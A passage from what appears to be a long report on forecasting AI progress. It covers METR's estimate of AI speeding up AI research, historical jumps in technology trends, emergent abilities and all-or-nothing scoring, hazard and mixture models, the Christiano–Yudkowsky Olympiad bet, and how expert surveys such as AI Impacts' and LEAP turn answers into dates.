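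Some of the surprise was avoidable. Mowshowitz points out that, six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier work on time horizons favoured the faster recent trend, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### The case for a slower feedback

An explosion requires r above 1, and the evidence for that is mixed. According to Whitfill and Wu, Ege Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 that returns might be high enough, but their evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. If r is close to 1, a small change in how quickly ideas get harder to find determines whether progress accelerates or fades. Tadepalli's 49% shows the same uncertainty with newer data.

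The compute bottleneck is another reason for doubt, but its strictest versions are hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. An overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software to improve about 2.1 times as fast. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of research, unless experiment computation also grew faster than usual. So if METR is right about both the pace and AI's share of it, the ceiling must be higher than that, though it could still be low enough to prevent the next doubling.

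*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AI may speed up these tasks while people still have to choose which research is worth doing.

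Even commentators who accept METR's result disagree about dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He notes that past observations are noisy and that small differences in an accelerating trend greatly change the forecast dates.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

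In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration of this kind, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's main training were the part most likely to accelerate, and that faster growth in physical computation was unlikely.

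The forecasters also said how their forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely change, at 20.5%. Beating humans on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would change their forecasts little, because many already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. The samples were small, and individual answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

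METR's later figure of 1.9 is closer to the study's threshold than it appears, because the two use different baselines. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely after growth in Epoch AI's index sped up from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024. If Anthropic's index behaves similarly, a further factor of 1.9 would make progress about 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024, and the all-developer figure of 1.4 would make it 2.6 times as fast. This comparison is rough, since index points may not track effective compute and the index covers little of the period from 2018 to 2024. The faster pace would also have to last two years to count.

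A larger panel underestimated progress on a related question. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, solving five of the fifteen problems.

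## Sudden jumps in progress

When a result arrives years before it was forecast, progress may have jumped, or the forecast may only have been too conservative. Telling which happened requires comparing the result with the earlier trend. AI Impacts, which runs the large surveys of AI researchers, has made this comparison for dozens of past technologies.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

The group picked a metric, such as the longest span of any bridge, and collected the records over time. It then fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the records before an event, and calculated what that trend would have predicted for the event's date. The size of the jump in years is

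jump = (new record − predicted value) ÷ (yearly progress on the earlier trend)

For an exponential trend, the calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends. Ten events each added more progress than the earlier rate would have produced in a century, and another five each added between ten and a hundred years' worth. A further 48 events departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier records were too irregular for Grace to count them as clear jumps.

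Nuclear weapons are a clear example of a sudden jump. The strength of explosives relative to TNT had risen from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. If the earlier trend was exponential, strength doubled every 500 years, so the jump of 11 doublings equalled about 5,600 years of progress. If the trend was linear, the jump equalled three million years. Grace suggests several possible reasons for it: physicists had only recently discovered fission, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

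The choice of curve matters much more for the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The ship lost money for years, and shipbuilders apparently took about forty years to make a larger one, so the hyperbola was badly wrong about later ships.

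Whether an advance counts as a sudden jump also depends on the metric. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. AI Impacts counts this as a large jump in the speed of sending 140 characters. But a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words, so the cable brought no progress in the speed of sending messages that long.

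### How common large jumps are

The sample of trends wasn't random, so ten large jumps in 37 trends may overstate the base rate. Grace mentions in a footnote that AI Impacts offered to pay people who sent in examples. The call for examples, which Discover magazine reported on, used nuclear weapons to illustrate what the group wanted.

Looking for jumps can make them seem much more common than they are, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose there are 1,000 technological trends and 1% of them contain a large jump. People looking for jumps find eight of the ten trends that have one, and researchers add 3% of the other 990, or about 30 trends, to the sample. Of the 38 trends in the sample, 21% contain a large jump, which is 21 times the true rate.

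The jumps also cluster. AI Impacts found at least seven jumps of more than ten years in the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic alone. Some famous breakthroughs caused no jump where we might expect one. Penicillin, for example, did not cause a jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis. The study shows that jumps of a century or more happen, but probably in a much smaller share of trends than the sample suggests.

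### The record of November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 169 to 174. At 14 points a year, those five points equal about four months of progress. AI Impacts would instead measure the jump by Fable 5.2's six-point lead over the trend line, which equals about five months of progress.

This is far below the ten years that AI Impacts required, but no AI model could realistically meet that standard. Ten years of progress on the index would be 140 points, and Fable 5.2 is only 120 points above a small version of StableLM, a very weak model from April 2023 that Epoch AI scores at 54. Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in any fast-moving field, even if their effects are large.

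Measurement error is a more serious problem. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI first scored GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, at 166. By November its score was 169, a revision more than half the size of the new jump. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call the new record notable but "just one data point".

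Later scores will be more informative. The best models of May 2027 should be close to the old line if Fable 5.2 was a lucky draw, about six points above it if there was a lasting jump, and about 13 points above it if the slope has doubled to 28 points a year. One later score is already available, for an internal Anthropic model that scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A commenter in the forum thread *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) considers this on trend, because the pace between two earlier Anthropic models would have led to 185 by mid-November, but two models are a very weak basis for a trend.

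### Jumps, steeper slopes and thresholds

People use "breakthrough" for at least three different events. Progress can jump to a higher level and then continue at its old pace. It can speed up without first jumping to a higher level. Or it can continue on its existing trend and reach a point where it starts to matter.

High-temperature superconductors are mostly a case of faster growth. From 1911, the highest temperature at which any known material carried electricity without resistance rose slowly, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new kind of material that worked at around 30 kelvin. A related one worked above 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125. AI Impacts counts the second material as a large jump, but Grace thinks it looks more like the start of a new rate of progress. She says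 the same of the Egyptian pyramids. In cases like these, a forecaster who records the jump but assumes progress will then return to its old rate will soon be wrong again.

Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can cause a sudden jump when it crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in ships. But it lacked the range, and aeroplanes kept getting faster for 16 years without affecting the speed record for the crossing. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes' speed and range had both improved gradually, but they could not compete for the record until their range reached about 1,600 miles.

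Forecasters can sometimes predict a jump of this kind. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a minimum speed to cross an ocean. Grace estimates about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing, far above the speed of any aeroplane of the 1950s. Anyone who noticed that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the speed record for delivering weapons would jump once rockets had the range.

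### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The best-known argument about jumps in AI also involved thresholds. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which collected many tasks that small models failed almost completely but larger ones suddenly did well on. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

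Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong characters or symbols, the same models improved smoothly with size.

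Scoring can create a jump. For example, if a task requires ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
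| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily. The last column stays near zero and then rises sharply, because its slope is 10p⁹, which is about 200 times as large at 90% as at 50%. On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would most likely both score zero or close to it, so the test would not show that the second was better.

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program with one serious bug may be useless. In such cases, the system's usefulness really does jump for people who need a correct result, even though the underlying skill grew smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly showed that a forecaster could anticipate such a jump by measuring performance on the individual steps.

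Video games may offer a current example. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that, within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. To win, a player has to survive a long series of fights. With 30 fights, raising the chance of surviving each from 95% to 99% would raise the win rate from 21% to 74%.

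Later research has found that scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by loss, a measure of their error in predicting text, instead of by size. On some tests the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in the same year that training a small model directly on a task makes the ability appear earlier. They used this to predict when larger models would acquire the ability without such training, though only for models with up to about four times as much training computation. Forecasters can therefore anticipate some of these jumps, but not very far ahead.

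### Putting a breakthrough into a forecast

A breakthrough that nobody can foresee still has a probability. The simplest model gives it a constant hazard *h*, which is the rate at which breakthroughs occur per year. The chance of at least one within *T* years is

P = 1 − e^(−hT)

With a hazard of 5% a year, the chance is 39% over ten years, and it reaches 50% after about 14.

History gives only a rough idea of how often large jumps occur. If the 37 records in the AI Impacts study covered an average of 200 years each, which is just a guess, ten large jumps would mean that any one trend has a 0.14% chance of a large jump each year, or 1.3% per decade, before correcting for how the group found its examples. Someone who follows 20 independent trends for a decade would have a 24% chance of seeing a large jump in at least one of them.

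The record for AI is too short to estimate the hazard precisely. Epoch AI's index goes back about five years and shows one clear change of pace, which suggests a hazard of 20% a year and a 45% chance of another change within three years. But at 95% confidence, the record is compatible with anything from one change in 200 years to slightly more than one a year, so the chance over three years could be anywhere between 1.5% and 96%.

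A constant hazard also implies that the amount of research makes no difference. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% and is proportional to research, and that research doubles every year, perhaps because AI does more and more of it. The chance of a breakthrough within five years is then 89% rather than 22%. The 89% figure is probably too high, because breakthroughs may also get harder to find.

A mixture of scenarios handles a different problem, which is not knowing what kind of world we are in. The forecaster gives each scenario a weight and a distribution of its own:

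F(t) = w × F_fast(t) + (1 − w) × F_slow(t)

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If his 20% came from a constant yearly chance, that chance would be about 11% and the median would be 2033. An intelligence explosion and full automation are not quite the same event, but his dates make more sense as a mixture of two scenarios, one where AI takes off within a few years and another where it takes much longer.

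Mixtures also change as time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% weight to a fast scenario with a hazard of 50% a year, and the rest to a slow one with a hazard of 2%. If nothing has happened after two years, the weight on the fast scenario should fall to 14%. With a single constant hazard, two years without the event would not change its chance of happening in the following year.

### Testing for a change of pace

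A structural-break test looks for a change that has already happened. The analyst fits one line to the whole record, then two lines that meet at a break, and asks whether the second version fits better by more than chance would explain. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test has to penalise the extra parameters. One common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n × ln(squared error ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

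Here *n* is the number of observations and *k* is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. A break adds two parameters, one for its date and one for the new slope. With 20 observations, the total squared error must fall by at least 26% to justify them.

Epoch AI used such an analysis to date the change of pace in its index to April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, so the change in the index seems to begin five months before its most likely cause. The estimated date may be imprecise, or something else may have contributed.

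In Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves, progress sped up on three measures: its own index, the time horizon and the index of mathematics. The curve that fit best overall had separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with a jump between them and a steeper slope for the reasoning models. The conclusion held when Epoch AI prepared the data in different ways, including one that keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

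Epoch AI's scores give an estimate of the size of that jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on its first day, about 5.2 points above what the old trend of 6 points a year predicted. That difference was more than ten months of progress at the old rate. The jump in November 2026 was slightly larger in points but equalled only about half as many months of progress, because the trend had become much steeper by then.

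A fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers have not recently trained their models for such conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The evidence for faster progress is good for this kind of work and much weaker for everything else.

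Sarma and colleagues call for monitoring that can detect discontinuities, instead of only extending trends. How quickly such monitoring could detect a change depends on how noisy the data are. In June 2026, Epoch AI's range for its index extended about four points above and below the trend line, which rose 14 points a year. If that rate doubled, new records would leave the range after three or four months. If it increased to 20 points a year, they would take at least eight months.

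### The gradual and the abrupt view

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether AI progress will jump suddenly. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, someone will build one that does it a little worse. Investors and companies will notice and fund the improvements in between. Progress could still be very fast.

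Yudkowsky expects general intelligence to have a critical threshold. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an argument for this view, which is that humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA but differ vastly in what they can do. This "lightly suggests" that a mind becomes far more powerful when the last component is in place. Someone who holds this view can also accept that crude early versions exist. The first cars, for example, were poor, so few people bought or invested in them, and they had little effect on horses until they suddenly became good enough.

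Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction on which they differed. In late 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold. The original challenge required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest, so Yudkowsky's estimate was of whether the ability would exist by the end of 2025.

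Christiano also calculated how much the result should affect an observer who had trusted both men equally. If an AI won gold, the observer should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability. If no AI won, the observer should favour Christiano by 92% to 84%, a ratio of only 1.1. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable for people to change their minds very little.

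In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the company as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano accepted that he had lost, but his more confident prediction held because the model did not solve the sixth and hardest problem.

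The wager is better evidence of the two men's expectations for mathematics than of sudden jumps. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level the year before, the kind of intermediate step that the gradual view predicts. Christiano's error was mainly about speed, since someone who expected gradual but rapid progress might have given gold a much higher chance than Yudkowsky did. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%.

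Christiano's more recent forecast illustrates that gradual progress can still be very fast. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there were no slowdown.

### Mathematics in 2026

The wager was about problems for teenagers, but a year later AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Patel (2026) describes this progress in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school contest. The Olympiad gold came in 2025. In 2026 AI solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though some may have been unsolved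 only because nobody had seriously tried. That autumn an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of the most famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI also released hundreds of other results.

This is a spectacular jump when measured by the number of important open problems AI has solved, which had been close to zero for the field's entire history. But solving an open problem, like crossing the Atlantic, means passing a threshold, so a model that is nearly good enough adds nothing to the count.

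Steady progress can therefore produce a burst of results. In a hypothetical example, the difficulty of 10,000 open problems follows a bell curve with an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 10, on a scale where AI improves by 14 points a year. The numbers are only meant to illustrate the pattern.

| Year | AI's ability | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 0 |
| 1 | 170 | 13 |
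| 2 | 184 | About 550 |
| 3 | 198 | About 4,200 |

Nothing about the AI's progress changes during these years. The results explode because so many problems have a similar difficulty.

The available measurements are consistent with progress that sped up and later crossed a threshold. Epoch AI's separate index of mathematics began rising faster when reasoning models arrived, two years before the famous results. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the index for mathematics and 166 overall, according to Lee. That four-point lead equals three or four months of progress at the overall pace, far less than the jump in solved problems. However, an index made of questions with known answers may be a poor measure of the ability to solve open ones, so a larger jump in research ability could have gone unrecorded.

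Some of the burst may also come from effort and timing. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun shot a shell 25 miles high, when the earlier known record was about one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building. Similarly, AI companies may have only recently begun to spend heavily on open problems. Patel describes the results as side projects that help promote coming models. Companies that release results in batches also make progress look more sudden than it is.

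### From mathematics to AI research

Patel draws a much larger conclusion from what happened in mathematics. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel's argument relies on AI research being even better suited to current models than mathematics is. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove things but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He adds that mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone knows why. Sifting thousands of ideas for those that make training more efficient would be extremely valuable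 AI research, even if mathematicians would find that kind of work dull.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that important results always need deep new questions. The comparison is weaker for checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, but to find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it. If one idea in a thousand is a real improvement, testing 10,000 ideas will almost certainly find at least one, while testing only 100 has about a 10% chance. Small experiments need less computing power, but their results don't always carry over to large models. AI could make up for this by choosing better ideas to test, though that requires the kind of judgement on which it has been weakest.

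Patel also argues from the history of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed. He may be right, but we now know which ideas to combine. Researchers in 2015 could also have tried a great many combinations that would have failed, and we can't tell from this example how many of them an AI would have had to try.

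Direct evidence on AI research is less dramatic than the evidence from mathematics. In the same autumn as the Millennium Prize result, METR found that AI still contributed little on its own to the most important parts of training. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. Patel himself agrees, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive in ordinary jobs.

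A sudden jump in AI research is still possible. Models were also failing at research mathematics shortly before they began to succeed, and a forecaster who looked only at solved problems would have had almost no warning. The results in mathematics are therefore a good reason to consider a sudden change in AI research more likely. They do not show when it would happen, because nobody has measured how far current models are from the threshold in AI research or how closely the problems there are bunched in difficulty. A more direct test would give an AI and a team of researchers the same number of chips and compare how much each improves training efficiency.

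## How surveys elicit dates from experts

The dates that forecasters get from surveying AI researchers depend heavily on how the question is worded and, to a lesser extent, on who chooses to reply.

### From a question to a headline date

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues shows how researchers combine thousands of guesses into a single year. The team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, about 1,600 of which didn't work. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to accept. In a trial, researchers offered $50 replied substantially more often than those offered nothing, so the team offered everyone $50. The survey took about 16 minutes. After at least four reminders, 2,778 people had taken part,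 or 15% of those with working addresses.

To keep the survey short, each person received a random selection of the questions, which produced 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Respondents were also randomly assigned one of two wordings. Half estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The other half estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier round, which the team kept so that the results would stay comparable.

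Either way, each respondent supplied three points on a curve. The team discarded impossible answers, such as probabilities that fell over time, and entered "never" as 100 million years. It then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. The probability density at *t* years from the survey is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over time. Suppose someone answers 5, 20 and 50 years, which were the middle answers for HLMI. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 reaches the three probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years, which is a good fit.

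Other answers fit badly, because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through three points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve puts it at 99.98%. He replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through every point, but this barely changed the combined result.

To combine the curves, the team averaged everyone's probability for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which was 2047 for HLMI. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few answers of "never" would determine the result. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

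An average probability can also hide disagreement. If half of a group says 0% and half says 100%, the average is 50%, although nobody thinks the chances are even. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so the FAOL date of 2116 is largely a compromise between these two groups.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two wordings gave very different results. These are the median answers:

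| Target | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years, 20 years and the longest period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% (50 years) |

Respondents asked to name a year typically gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30%. In the fitted and averaged curves, the first group reached 50% after 17 years and the second after 34. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups in nearly equal numbers. It would have been 2040 with only the first wording, or 2057 with only the second.

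Since the computer assigned the wording at random, the two groups should have held similar views to begin with. Grace and colleagues do not establish what caused the difference. The people who gave probabilities made later forecasts throughout, including at the start, where they typically gave a 10% chance within ten years, while the other group gave it within five. This counts against the explanation that unsure respondents move their probabilities towards 50%, which would make their early probabilities too high and their late ones too low.

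Respondents may instead take the years in the question as a hint about the relevant period. If so, a survey that offered 5, 10 and 20 years would get earlier dates than one that offered 50, 100 and 200. Or perhaps people who have to name a year choose one they can easily picture, such as a year within their own careers. In that case, changing the years offered to the other group would make no difference. An experiment with several sets of years could tell these explanations apart.

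### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The difference between the HLMI and FAOL dates is much larger, at 69 years, and it exceeded 60 years in all three published rounds. Random assignment makes it unlikely that more sceptical people got the FAOL question.

The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when four specific occupations would be automated and named another that they expected to be among the last. Thinking about hard cases could have made them more cautious. If so, people should also give later dates for HLMI when they first have to name the hardest tasks. The survey provides some support for this explanation, because respondents gave later dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI, even though HLMI includes everything that both do.

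The instructions also differed, since only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". If this explains the gap, adding the same assumption to the FAOL question should remove it. The size of the gap makes this explanation doubtful. In Adamczewski's version of the published curves, HLMI reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, while FAOL reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. For disruption to account for the whole difference, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance that it would have blocked full automation in 2051, and a 38% chance in 2110. Temporary disruptions could explain why the chance falls, but 60% within 28 years is implausibly high.

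Finally, respondents may think that an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for the result. If so, the gap should persist when the same person answers both questions side by side. If the gap comes only from the wording, many people should notice the conflict and bring their dates closer together.

In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extrapolated from that rate. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because most areas could reach human level while some tasks remained out of reach.

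Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. He pools the answers and uses the median probability for each year instead of the mean, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement and has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. The range of opinion is more informative than any of these dates, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

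### How the dates have moved

The series began with a 2016 survey of authors from two machine-learning conferences, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes. The survey's definition of HLMI was more demanding than most earlier ones, which by itself should lead to later dates.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
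| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also expanded from two venues to six, but this hardly affected the HLMI date, since authors from the new venues gave nearly the same date. The FAOL dates are less reliable, partly because only 202 people answered the FAOL question in 2022.

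When a date changes between surveys, either people have changed their minds or different people have replied. A 2019 survey made these easier to tell apart by contacting participants from 2016 again, along with a new sample. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* that the new sample gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, similar to the 2016 forecast, so the stable date was not an accident of who replied in 2016.

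AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. So the widely quoted date of 2047 reflects what researchers believed in October 2023, almost a year before the first reasoning models.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. When it began in 2025, it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Members explain their forecasts in writing. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in the first three. Other forecasters can use these explanations to see where they disagree with a panellist, which they couldn't do from a date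 alone.

A fixed panel also makes changes in opinion easier to measure. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The comparison includes only people who answered both times, so new members can't explain these increases.

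The spring survey also produced the AGI forecast of 2050, which is the median expert's date if the panel recognises AGI before 2100. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of that happening, but the superforecaster's date was slightly earlier, at 2047.

Answers to a question about METR's time horizon can be compared directly with trend extension. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. At four to seven months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours between February and September 2027. The experts either expected a sharp slowdown or gave the trend little weight.

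### When a share of votes became a probability

Many questions about AI have no official answer. If a survey asks whether progress will be "rapid", people may still disagree about the answer when the forecast date arrives. LEAP handles some of these questions by asking members to predict what the panel will decide. This lets the Institute score the forecasts, but it means members are predicting the panel's opinion as well as what happens in AI.

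One of the first LEAP surveys described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

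Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. A predicted vote share is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Even the probability of a panel's verdict can differ from the probability of the event, as titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

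0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

Suppose that 90% and 20% are the shares of panellists who would choose "rapid" in the two cases. The average share is also 36%, but the most likely share is 20%. The Institute's scoring rule rewards answering with the average, though few people would work this out during a survey.

The calculation also works in reverse, from an expert's answer to their probability. An expert who expects these voting shares and answers 23% must think that rapid progress has only a (23 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 4% chance. If the expert instead expects only 10% of panellists to choose "rapid" by mistake, the same answer implies a 16% chance. An expert who misread the question may have meant a 23% chance. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, so nobody can recover what the experts believed from the published average.

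The Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute defended asking about the panel because this allows forecasts to be scored, and because even a stubborn expert can predict others' votes impartially. titotal accepts that scoring is useful, but recommends also asking experts directly for their own probability. The error affected one of 18 questions, though that question was among the few about AI progress in general.

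Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no better option than "slow", and the list may have made fast progress seem more normal to them.

The AGI question avoids the main error, since it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

### Who chooses to answer

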